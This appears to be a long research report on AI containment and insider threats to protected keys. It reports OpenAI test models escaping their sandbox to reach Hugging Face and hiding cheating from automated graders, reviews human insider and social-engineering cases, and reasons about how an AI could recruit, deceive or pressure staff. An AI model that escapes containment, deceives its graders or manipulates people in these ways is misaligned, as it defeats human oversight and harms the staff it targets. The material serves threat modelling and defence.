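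Many of the tasks may have been impossible, which helps explain the agents' persistence. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal tests. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes.

The models got out without persuading anyone. OpenAI found that they sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders, but it saw little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. The people around the test still made the escape easier by giving many workloads a shared password for the server, letting the run continue in June, and restarting testing after closing only the routes they knew about. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

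The case is therefore weak evidence about persuasion, but strong evidence that a single permitted connection can defeat the rest of an isolation scheme. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* makes the same point using Check Point's finding, from earlier in 2026, that data could leave another OpenAI sandbox (a closed environment for running code) even though ordinary web traffic was blocked. OpenAI fixed that weakness in February, and there was no sign that anyone had used it in a real attack.

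OpenAI has since removed the package server from the research environment and cut back outgoing connections. High-risk work may no longer reach the internet directly or through other systems, but it can use a service that holds stored copies of internet content when a task needs it. Two independent layers of network controls enforce these limits. Monitoring software now alerts staff to worrying behaviour, and they are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The new setup is much stricter, but it is still not an air gap.

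### Calls for a true air gap

Some security specialists thought OpenAI should have gone further. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, as saying that air-gapping "kind of isn't optional anymore". Sidhu argues that agents will look for a flaw in each layer of software between them and their goal, so the last layer should not be software.

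In October more than 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter asking companies to keep models off the internet by default if they are capable of hacking, as Kervin (2026) reported in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*. According to ВолиньPost's *«Хрещені батьки ШІ» і 406 науковців закликали негайно відключити штучний інтелект*, the signatories, from 34 countries, want isolation first and independent oversight afterwards. They regard the companies' voluntary commitments as inadequate and call for an international body to set standards.

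A true air gap would have closed the route that the models took in July, because no flaw in a package server can lead to the internet if the server isn't connected to it. Staff would also have had to choose the packages, carry them in, and take the results out. At Natanz and the embassy, the defenders trusted the machines inside and needed to worry about what came in. In a model test, the software that might cause harm is inside from the start, so whatever leaves needs at least as much care as whatever comes in. Researchers also have to read some of what leaves, or there would be no point in running the test.

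The main practical objection is that sealed tests may underestimate what a model can do. Dan Lahav, who runs the AI testing company Irregular, argued in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that evaluators have to get as close as possible to the real threat, and that some models may need controlled access to the internet. This concern is reasonable for tests of how a model behaves among live websites and real companies, but less convincing for ExploitGym, which OpenAI had intended to run without internet access.

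Cost and time are harder to overcome. Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI also called for air-gapped networks, but ZURB reported that she thinks companies won't spend the money "until they're forced to". The delay would affect outside evaluators most. Chris Canal of the evaluation company EquiStamp said in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* that evaluators used to have about five weeks to test a model before its release and now sometimes have five days. That leaves little time to carry tools into an isolated laboratory and work out why something doesn't run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute resumed most of its testing in October with tighter access controls and live monitoring, after its agents had acted against real people in a test with internet access.

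Others doubt that the incidents call for anything so drastic. Aviv Nahum, who runs Above Security, called them "preventable security mistakes" in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026). That description fits some of the other 2026 cases better than it fits OpenAI's. Models from Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during tests, and Insurance Journal reported that their test environments had accidentally given them access. Irregular, Lahav's company, acknowledged that its misconfigurations had let models onto the internet in some evaluations.

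Either better configuration or an air gap would have prevented those accidents, but an air gap is easier to check. A firewall can look secure while one wrong setting leaves a way out. If a machine has no cable and no radio, a wrong setting can't put it online; someone would have to plug something in.

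## How have insiders been recruited, and how were they caught?

Some of the most damaging insiders on record decided to act without being recruited, then looked for somebody to take what they had. In the best-documented cases, another person usually exposed the insider, or the insider went public, and monitoring software played little part.

Most people who carried malware across air gaps seem not to have known they were doing so. The table below covers only people who knew what they were doing, or what someone was asking them to do.

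| Case | Who made the first move | Motive | Time until discovery | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Hanssen, FBI | Hanssen | Money, excitement, a wish to feel clever | 21 years, with long breaks | A source inside Russian intelligence |
| Edward Snowden, NSA | Snowden | Conviction, by his own account | Almost 11 months | His own disclosures |
| Coinbase's support contractors | Criminals | Money | About four months, if a lawsuit is right | A worker photographing her screen |
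| Tesla employee | A criminal group | None; the employee refused | Weeks | The employee's report |
| North Korean remote workers | The workers, posing as ordinary applicants | Income for the state | Up to six years, across many employers | A federal investigation |

### Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen spent most of his 25-year FBI career in the units that dealt with Soviet spies. In November 1979 he delivered a package to an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, and offered his services. He stopped in 1981, after his wife found him reading a GRU message in their basement. He volunteered again in 1985, this time to the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, stopped in 1991, and resumed in 1999. In all he spied for about nine years. The US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) lists payments to him totaling more than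 $570,000 in cash. His disclosures contributed to the execution of at least three people who had been informing for the United States.

The inspectors interviewed Hanssen at length and found no single motive. He had low self-esteem and wanted to show that he was cleverer than his colleagues. Spying had fascinated him since childhood, he liked the money, and he thought he would get away with it. By 1999 he was also in debt, and he hoped for about $100,000 to last him until retirement. He looked nothing like a spy to his colleagues. He had six children, went to mass every day, didn't drink heavily or gamble, and held strongly anti-Communist views.

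The FBI's internal security relied on trust. In 25 years it never gave Hanssen a polygraph test or asked him to complete a financial disclosure form, and it repeated his background check only once. He put KGB cash into a savings account in his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. He searched the FBI's case system for his own name and address to see whether anyone suspected him. The system could record such searches, but nobody reviewed the records unless someone had already made an allegation.

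Colleagues knew that Hanssen talked about secret operations to people who had no need to know, and some tried informally to keep material away from him. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. The supervisor dismissed the report, partly because the FBI had no procedure for passing it on.

More suspicion would not necessarily have helped, because it can fall on the wrong person. The FBI spent years looking for its most damaging mole at the CIA instead of in its own ranks, and intensively investigated a CIA officer whom it later exonerated. After Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Russia, was arrested in 1994, some FBI managers proposed random polygraph tests. Their superiors refused, largely because they feared that the tests would incriminate innocent staff.

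In late 2000, a source on the Russian side provided the material that exposed Hanssen. It included a recording of him speaking as "Ramon", the name he used with the KGB, and his colleagues recognised his voice, according to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances. The FBI arrested him in February 2001, two months before he had to retire.

### Edward Snowden and the two-person response

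Better financial checks might have caught Hanssen, but they would probably have found nothing on Edward Snowden, since there is no public evidence that anyone paid him. Snowden worked for contractors at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. He was a system administrator, and maintaining the computers gave him access to files that most employees couldn't reach. He began copying documents in bulk at an NSA site in Hawaii in July 2012. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) puts the total at more than 1.5 million.

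Snowden has said he wanted the public to know about mass surveillance, and that his breaking point was the director of national intelligence's testimony to Congress in March 2013. The committee replies that he started copying documents eight months before that testimony, and only weeks after a manager rebuked him for an angry email. Its review is openly hostile to him, and its staff did not interview him or speak directly to his co-workers. A critique published by The Century Foundation, a think tank, called the review's summary "aggressively dishonest" and one-sided. The dates don't establish his motive, because someone can hold a conviction for years before a quarrel at work makes them act on it. One colleague from an earlier posting did remember him saying that the government had overreached on surveillance.

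Several safeguards failed to stop Snowden. His job included moving large numbers of files between servers, so the copying set off no alerts. A fellow administrator asked about the amount of storage he was using, but Snowden had an explanation that fitted his duties. A knowing insider himself, he also used social engineering on other insiders. He got several colleagues, who didn't know what he was doing, to share their credentials, which gave him access to material that his own account could not open. One of them later lost a security clearance and resigned.

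The vetting was weak too. When investigators renewed his background check in 2011, they did not verify his earlier job at the CIA and found no character references beyond the two he had supplied, his mother and his girlfriend. By then, the CIA had refused to give him access again because of an entry in a shared clearance database, but the NSA had checked the database before the entry appeared.

In December 2012 Snowden tried to contact the journalist Glenn Greenwald. In May 2013 he told his supervisor he needed medical leave, then flew to Hong Kong. His employer reported him missing to NSA security on 5 June, the day Greenwald published the first story.

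Later that month, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that about 1,000 administrators had comparable access in parts of the agency's networks, and that most were contractors (The Washington Times, 2013). One remedy Alexander was considering, according to Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions*, would require two people with similar authority and experience to be present before anyone could reach highly sensitive data, even for routine maintenance. This is a form of two-person integrity, the rule that nobody may be alone with a protected asset or carry out a critical action alone.

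The committee concluded that a few fairly simple measures, including two-person control over copying to removable media, would have greatly reduced what Snowden took or stopped him. That seems right for a man who worked alone, but less certain for one whose colleagues trusted him enough to share their credentials.

The rule was also hard to introduce. The NSA drew up 40 security improvements and told Congress in June 2015 that it had completed 34. The Department of Defense Inspector General examined seven of the most important and reported in August 2016 that three were not effectively in place. The agency had not reduced the number of people with privileged access or the number allowed to move data on removable media. It had only partly introduced two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms, and the auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited.

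### Two offers of a bribe

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced that criminals had "bribed and recruited" a group of its overseas customer support agents. According to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), the agents copied customers' account data but did not expose passwords, keys or funds. The criminals used the data to pose as Coinbase staff and trick customers into sending them cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information about the criminals.

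The agents worked in India for TaskUs, an outsourcing company. The technology writer Molly White notes that such agents reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year. Customers who sued TaskUs claim that the criminals paid $200 for each photograph of a screen, according to CryptoNewz's *Coinbase Data Hack Suspect Named*. At that price, 25 photographs would have earned an agent a year's salary. TaskUs has called an earlier customer suit meritless.

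The same lawsuit alleges that one employee joined the scheme as early as September 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges*. Former TaskUs employees told Reuters that someone caught a worker photographing her work computer with her own phone, and that Coinbase heard about it immediately. This happened in January 2025, four months before the public announcement, according to the Reuters story in Claims Journal (2025), which puts the cost of the wider breach at up to $400 million. TaskUs laid off 226 staff. A person familiar with the incident told Fortune (2025) that the criminals had also targeted other outsourcing firms, sometimes successfully.

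The agents needed to see customer records to do their jobs, and a computer can't record that somebody has pointed a phone at its screen. Physical security failed because a worker could use a personal phone next to confidential data.

Low pay only partly explains the appeal of such offers. Peter Williams was the general manager of a US defence contractor when he sold its hacking tools to a Russian broker. The court ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

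Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian, tried and failed to bribe an employee at Tesla's Nevada factory in 2020. He had met the employee years earlier, got back in touch through WhatsApp on 16 July, and travelled to the United States two weeks later. According to Pressman (2020), in *The FBI broke up a Russian hacker plot to extort millions*, they went sightseeing together for several days, then had dinner and many rounds of drinks before Kriuchkov explained what he wanted. His group would pay the employee to put malware on Tesla's network, then steal data and demand money from the company.

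The employee told Tesla, which called the FBI, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. Kriuchkov kept coming back to negotiate, unaware that the FBI was listening. Pressman says Kriuchkov offered $1 million, though SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot* gives the sum as $500,000. The FBI arrested him as he was about to leave the country. He pleaded guilty, and the judge sentenced him to roughly the time he had already served, followed by deportation.

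Either sum would have tempted many people, and Kriuchkov had chosen somebody he already knew. The employee spoke up before there was any malware to detect, so no technical control had to work.

### Hired under a false name

North Korea can place insiders in Western companies without recruiting existing employees. Its computer specialists apply for remote jobs under stolen or invented identities, and the companies that hire them give them access. Most of the known schemes aim to earn wages, which help the government get around sanctions, but some workers also steal data.

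The employer usually sends a laptop to an address in the United States. Someone there keeps it switched on and connected so that the worker can control it from abroad and appear to be in the country. A house with many such machines is called a laptop farm. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, who had run one from her home in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. Prosecutors said that the organisers first contacted her through LinkedIn, and that her scheme involved jobs at 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. The security company CrowdStrike counted more than 320 companies that had hired such workers in the year to mid-2025, over three times as many as in the year before.

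In October 2026 US authorities charged 14 more people, searched over 40 homes in Texas and seized about 187 computers. The indictment describes jobs at more than 70 companies between 2019 and 2025 and about $3 million in pay (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*). That averages about $43,000 per company, well under a year's salary for most American software jobs, so many of the workers probably didn't last long in any one job.

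The identity check at hiring was the safeguard that failed. Employers have improved it, but the schemes have adapted. According to an FBI advisory that Otto describes, the workers now pay US citizens to attend interviews, take drug tests and look after the laptops, and they seek helpers who are short of money. The FBI found no single warning sign that identifies these workers, because most of their habits resemble normal remote work. It recommends several checks, repeated throughout employment, and warns that crude filters would turn away qualified applicants.

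Anyone planning to reach a physical trust anchor this way couldn't replace a part in an HSM over a video call. The laptop hosts suggest a partial solution, since they do physical chores for employers they may never have met.

### What larger collections of cases show

Individual cases can mislead, so researchers have also compiled them. The largest public collection on American spies comes from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department centre that studies personnel security. In *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), its researcher Katherine Herbig analysed 173 people who had spied, or tried to, since 1947. Of those who began after 1990, two-thirds had volunteered and 80% had received no payment. Compared with earlier spies, more were motivated by loyalty to another country or cause and fewer by money. Some unpaid spies may still have hoped for money, so the payment figures don't measure motive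 directly.

An earlier PERSEREC report, by Herbig and Martin Wiskoff in 2002, found that about a quarter of the spies had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they began. This is useful to a recruiter who can find people during such a crisis, but much less useful to an employer, because most people who go through one don't become spies.

The CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University collects cases from ordinary companies as well as government. Its 2005 study with the US Secret Service examined 49 acts of computer sabotage and found that most of the insiders had already behaved in ways that worried colleagues. Most also committed the sabotage after a setback at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute. CERT's 2012 study of fraud at financial firms found that insiders' frauds went undiscovered for an average of 32 months. Audits, customers' complaints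 and suspicious colleagues uncovered most of them.

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, use some of the worst failures to draw ten lessons about what organisations wrongly assume. One mistake is to think that background checks will solve the problem, since Hanssen and Snowden both passed theirs. Another is to expect that somebody will act on warning signs. Bunn and Sagan also caution against assuming that insiders never conspire, which is a serious concern for any rule that relies on two people watching each other. In 1984, two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards acted together to assassinate her. The guide covers only selected disasters, so it can't show how often protection fails.

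A more basic weakness of all these collections is that they contain only insiders who were discovered. Suppose 100 insiders are at work, half of them careless and half careful, and investigators catch eight in ten of the careless ones but only one in ten of the careful ones. A database of those caught would contain 40 careless insiders and five careful ones. Anyone studying it would conclude that almost nine in ten insiders are careless, when the true figure is half.

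Hanssen was nearly missing from the data. If the Russian source had come forward a few months later, the FBI would have known him only as a retired agent with average to favourable performance reviews. The true average time to detection is probably longer than the recorded one, which leaves out everyone who is still undetected. Money may also be overrepresented among the recorded motives, because payments leave traces that ideological beliefs don't.

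Failed recruitment attempts are often missing from the public record too. The Tesla case is public because the employee reported the offer and the FBI made an arrest. An employee who refuses and tells nobody leaves no record, and companies that dismiss a bribed employee have good reasons to keep quiet. Nobody therefore knows what proportion of people accept a stranger's bribe to betray their employer.

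### Could an AI system do the recruiter's job?

None of these insiders is known to have dealt with an AI recruiter, so any answer has to be inferred from what human recruiters did and what the insiders seem to have needed.

Attention could be the easiest thing for an AI system to supply. Kriuchkov spent three weeks and several trips on one employee, while a language model can keep up many conversations at once, which gives it a better chance of reaching someone during a divorce or after a quarrel with a manager. But anyone it approaches might report it. If one person in ten would do so, the chance that nobody has reported anything after 20 approaches is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Approaching many people therefore helps the attacker mainly when nobody acts on the reports, as happened with the one about Hanssen's cash, or when the people approached work for different companies that don't share reports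 with each other.

The cases provide much less support for the idea that good arguments can turn a loyal employee. Snowden seems to have made up his mind before he wrote to any journalist. Ana Montes, a US defence analyst who spied for Cuba out of conviction until her arrest in 2001, was recruited, but she already opposed US policy in Central America, and a friend introduced her to Cuban intelligence. An AI system would probably have the most success with staff who already had serious doubts about their employer, and being patient with them might help it more than arguing well.

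The Coinbase case suggests that recruiters can pay insiders for help without befriending them first. An AI system with funds could make the same kind of offer as a criminal gang. However, the support agents earned less than $5,000 a year, so the case is a poor guide to what it would cost to bribe a well-paid, carefully chosen key holder, who also has more to lose.

The evidence is strongest for false identities. Hundreds of companies have hired people who lied about who they were, and the deception happened mostly online, where an AI system would be at little disadvantage. False identities would therefore help an AI system get jobs that can be done remotely and find local helpers. They would help little with jobs that require a person to turn up, show a passport and work beside colleagues for years.

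Human recruiters have also relied on meetings, trust, leverage and protection, which look harder for an AI system to provide. Meetings may matter less than they seem to. During his three successful periods as a spy, Hanssen never met his handlers or told them his name. They communicated by letter and left packages for each other at agreed places. He had already decided to spy, though, and someone who is still hesitating may want to meet the recruiter in person. But travelling to meet the Tesla employee put Kriuchkov within reach of the FBI, a risk that an AI system doesn't run.

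Trust is a bigger obstacle, because each side fears a trap. In 1993 Hanssen approached a GRU officer in a garage and offered him a package of secrets. The officer refused it, and Russia formally complained to the US government, apparently believing that the FBI had staged the approach. Hanssen had chosen the KGB in 1985 partly because he thought it more professional than the GRU. An unknown contact on the internet has no such reputation, and a sensible employee would suspect a fraud or a police operation. That suspicion hinders an AI system that stays anonymous, but not one that passes itself off as a known company or a real person. Before the Binance theft of October 2026, for example, an engineer downloaded malware from attackers posing as an employer.

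Leverage would probably work for an AI system too. Once somebody has taken part in a crime, a recruiter can threaten to expose them, and that threat can be as effective in writing as in person. North Korean workers have threatened former managers and demanded money in return for not releasing stolen data. But they have also sent paid helpers to intimidate companies in person, which suggests that messages alone didn't always work.

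An AI system can offer a recruit almost no protection. A state can give a spy a new home, as Russia did for Snowden, although the published evidence does not show that he had arranged this in advance. The lack of refuge is a strong reason to refuse for someone who expects to be caught, but it matters less to someone who doesn't. Hanssen told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great.

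The largest difference may be how long the insider has to keep going. Hanssen made thousands of improper searches, and each one gave the FBI a chance to notice him. Fraud also lasts for months or years, because the insider keeps stealing. An attack on a physical trust anchor might need only one act, such as presenting a card or plugging in a drive. A recruiter, human or AI, would then have to keep the insider's loyalty for only a few days, and colleagues would have far less time to notice anything wrong.

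## How often do staff give access to a stranger who deceives them?

In field experiments, a single attempt at deception has worked on anything from 2% to more than 60% of the people approached, depending heavily on the request. Unlike spies and bribed employees, the people deceived did not knowingly help an attacker. An attacker doesn't have to pay such people or change their loyalties. People, not AI systems, did the deceiving in all of the experiments.

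### Office keys

In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (2015), Bullée, Montoya and colleagues at the University of Twente in the Netherlands sent 31 people to the offices of 118 employees to ask for their office keys. Half of the visitors also used authority, a standard persuasion technique. The researchers had warned a randomly chosen half of the employees about this kind of deception beforehand.

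Of the employees who had received no warning, 62.5% handed over their keys, compared with 37.0% of those who had been warned. Authority made no significant difference, though a sample of 118 could miss a modest effect. Most people evidently didn't need much pressure. Staff often gave up a whole key ring, including the keys to their homes and cars, according to the University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017).

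The team got a similar result in a second experiment, which Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2018) describe in *Physical location of smart key activators*. This time 27 visitors approached 116 employees, and 58.6% handed over their keys.

People are poor at predicting whether they would give access to a stranger who deceives them. In *Psychological manipulation*, published by the research centre CREST, Bullée reports that only 3% of Dutch academic researchers in a survey said they would give a stranger their office key. An organisation therefore learns very little by asking its staff whether they would refuse.

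Warnings may also become less effective over time. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, a study by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, four students phoned 48 university researchers and asked them to install a program from an untrusted website. Twelve of the 26 who had received no warning complied, compared with one of the 11 warned a week earlier and six of the 11 warned two weeks earlier.

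These groups are too small to show how fast a warning fades. The team also counted anyone who couldn't remember the warning as unwarned, so the groups were no longer random. Still, everyone in the two-week group remembered it, so forgetting can't explain why so many complied. Koning and Bullée summarise a 2020 analysis of 19 studies, with about 23,000 participants, that suggests a slower decline. On average, training had a medium-sized effect that faded slightly over time, but about a third of the programmes had no effect or made people more vulnerable.

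### Lost USB drives

Most known attacks on air-gapped networks needed somebody to plug in a USB drive. To see how readily people do this, Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues left 297 drives around a University of Illinois campus in April 2015 (*Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*). Files on the drives notified the researchers when somebody opened them on a computer with an internet connection. The experiment had no training group.

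People took 290 of the drives and opened files on 135, or 45% of all the drives. The first was in use within six minutes. Since someone could plug in a drive without opening anything, Tischer and colleagues put the share plugged in between 45% and 98%. But they also counted 36 drives that people returned without connecting, which lowers the maximum to about 86%.

Most of the finders seem to have meant well. Of the 62 who answered a survey, 68% said they wanted to return the drive and 18% said they were curious. Most (68%) had taken no precautions. Five protected themselves by using a spare computer or a university one, and one wrote, "I sacrificed a university computer." Using an employer's computer this way may be sensible for the finder, but the employer would not want it.

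The experiment largely succeeded despite informal warnings. On the second day, students began discussing the drives on social media, and someone who appeared to work in IT told readers not to plug them in.

Only seven of the 62 respondents were staff, so the result is better evidence about students than about staff. Rates also vary between places. Tischer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people opened only 17% of 200 drives left in public spaces in four cities. To carry out this kind of attack, an AI system would also have to arrange for a person to leave the drives.

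### Phishing training at a hospital system

The largest of these experiments tested phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get someone to open a malicious link or reveal a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated attacks on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health in 2023, with one message a month to each employee. The health system randomly assigned the employees to five groups. When they clicked on a link, four groups saw different kinds of training and the fifth saw only an error page.

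Between 1.8% and 30.8% of recipients clicked, depending on the message. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. The training reduced the average failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points. Employees who had recently completed the separate annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

One reason is that few people paid attention to the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later, though they may already have been more careful.

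The trial measured only the employees, not the technical defences around them. The health system set its email filters to let the test messages through, and a click counted as a failure even though a real attacker might have needed the person to do more. The trial's advantage over smaller studies is that its control group received the same messages. Without a control group, a run of unconvincing messages could be mistaken for an improvement in the staff.

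### From one attempt to a whole organisation

An attacker who can use any employee's access needs to deceive only one employee. If each of n employees has a probability p of being deceived, independently of the others, the probability that at least one is deceived is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table shows this probability for the weakest and strongest messages from San Diego, and for a message that deceives 10% of recipients.

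| Chance of deceiving one person | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 17% | 84% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 30.8% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

Even the weakest message would therefore probably work on at least one person in a department of 100. Employees' decisions aren't fully independent, though, because someone who spots the deception can warn the others or get the message blocked.

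Repeated attempts also deceive more people. In San Diego, Ho and colleagues found that hundreds of people who had avoided seven messages clicked on the eighth. They conclude that studies with only one or a few attempts very likely underestimate how many people attackers can deceive. On average, about 13% of recipients clicked on each message. If everyone had been equally likely to click every time, about two-thirds would have clicked at least once in eight months. In fact 56% did, which suggests that some people are more careful than others.

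Real attackers get many attempts. UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month, and its gateway blocks half of them. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) estimates that even if the defences worked 99.9% of the time, roughly 15,000 potentially malicious messages could reach staff each month.

The formula applies when any employee can give the attacker the needed access. If only two people hold the cards for an HSM, the attacker has to deceive both of them. Being able to target thousands of other employees helps only if one of them can provide a way to reach the card holders.

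### Why a guarded site may do better

Rates from universities and hospitals may overstate how often the people around a well-protected key would give a stranger access. Visitors are normal on a campus, and an office key may not seem valuable to its owner. At one of IANA's key ceremonies, a stranger's request for a card would be extraordinary, and the card holder would have a script to follow and witnesses in the room. Sites that protect such keys can also choose experienced staff. In Bullée's phishing experiment, young employees with a few years of service were the most vulnerable, according to CREST.

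Regular drills might keep staff alert, but the evidence is mixed. Only one person in 11 complied a week after the telephone warning, but the San Diego employees benefited little from eight monthly exercises. Bullée recommends regular training in varied forms, because repeating the same message could be counterproductive.

A guard at the gate also doesn't guarantee careful behaviour inside. Somebody plugged an infected drive into a laptop on a US military base in 2008, and several NSA employees shared their credentials with Edward Snowden. None of the experiments took place at a site like these, so they don't provide a rate for one. The rate is probably lower than 62.5% for a single unexpected request, but a patient attacker could ask more than once or first give staff a reason to expect the request.

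### Binance: five months and two engineers

Three months after deceiving one engineer, the attackers who robbed Binance in October 2026 deceived another with sham job interviews. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) notes that fake interviews are a well-known hacking technique, but they still worked here.

Using a job interview may have helped, because someone looking for a new job has a good reason not to tell colleagues, who might have recognised the deception. The theft doesn't provide a success rate, though, because engineers who ignore fake recruiters go uncounted.

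After the interview, the attackers relied much less on deceiving people. They apparently didn't have to deceive the two wallet developers whose systems they took over. The internal AI tool they hijacked on the way was useful to them because of its access. As far as the published accounts show, it didn't persuade anyone, so the case is not evidence of AI persuasion.

Donnelly calculates that the thieves took most of the money in about twenty minutes. Binance then suspended deposits and withdrawals. Cabral (2026) reported in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* that the exchange later rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, and Donnelly both attribute the theft to North Korean hackers. Donnelly adds that another exchange, Bitget, had lost $387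 million in the same way five weeks earlier.

The published findings do not specifically address hardware-held keys. In its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, Binance reported no sign of a leaked key, but it did not mention HSMs or say how it stored the keys.

If the keys were in HSMs, the devices signed the thieves' requests without revealing the keys, much as the hardware wallets did at Bybit. If the keys were in ordinary software, the theft didn't test HSMs.

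### Are people the weakest link?

Security professionals often describe people as the weakest link. They reason that attackers will get around good technology by deceiving somebody, so an organisation should concentrate on training and testing its staff. Ho and colleagues mention that their own institution tells employees to "Be a Human Firewall". Others argue that somebody will always make a mistake, so a well-designed system should survive it. Burda (2024) expresses this view in the title of a thesis on phishing, *Let the weakest link fail, but gracefully*.

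The high failure rates support the first view, but the training results are less encouraging. The experiments also provide little support for the idea that a few careless people cause the problem. In San Diego, only 3.5% of employees failed four or more times, and dismissing all of them would have left about 94% of the people who ever clicked. At Illinois, the people who opened the drives had about the same knowledge of computers as their peers.

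The Binance case shows that a system's design can change how far attackers get before anyone stops them. Both engineers made a similar mistake, but Binance noticed the first one and lost no money at that point. After the second, the attackers got from one engineer's computer to the service that signs payments.

The design view also has a weakness, since people run the additional layers of protection too. The attackers tried again after Binance dealt with the first intrusion, and a system that survives one mistake may not survive several.

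Training works best when access also requires several people to agree. If an attacker has to deceive three people separately, and each is as easy to deceive as the employees in the first key experiment, the chance of deceiving all three is 0.625³, or about 24%, without a warning. With the warning, it falls to 0.37³, or about 5%. The same training is poor protection for a door with one key holder, because it still leaves more than one person in three vulnerable. The calculation assumes that the three people decide independently. The signers at Bybit did not, because they all relied on the same altered application.

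## How persuasive are AI systems compared with people?

In text conversations, recent AI systems change people's opinions more than expert human persuaders do. They matched human experts at getting people to click on a deceptive link in one small experiment, but did much worse in a large one. Most participants were volunteers or ordinary office staff with little at stake. The results are therefore useful for comparing AI with human persuaders, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often a trained key holder would give in to either.

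### Changing opinions and raising money

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report the most thorough comparison so far. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. They registered their plans for each experiment in advance, which makes it harder to report only the flattering results.

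Three of the experiments measured opinions. Each participant rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or one of several leading AI models, and then rated their agreement again. The discussions lasted a median of about 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political. A persuader's effect is how many percentage points higher agreement was after the discussion than in the control group.

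The researchers gave most of the human persuaders strong reasons to do well, including prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the ten policy positions that everyone argued for.

| Human persuaders | Number | Experience or preparation | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
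| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | Best performers among 1,154 online workers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About eight more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

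The AI models had an average effect of 13 or 14 points, depending on the estimation method. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders.

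After coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The coaching let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations.

The AI's lead seems to have come from the amount of information it could supply. Its average message had 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI models to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A slow channel with short messages would therefore remove the AI's advantage over people, but the AI would still be about as persuasive as a coached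 champion debater.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI model or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Measuring donations matters because earlier research found that an AI's effect on opinions can be unrelated to its effect on behaviour.

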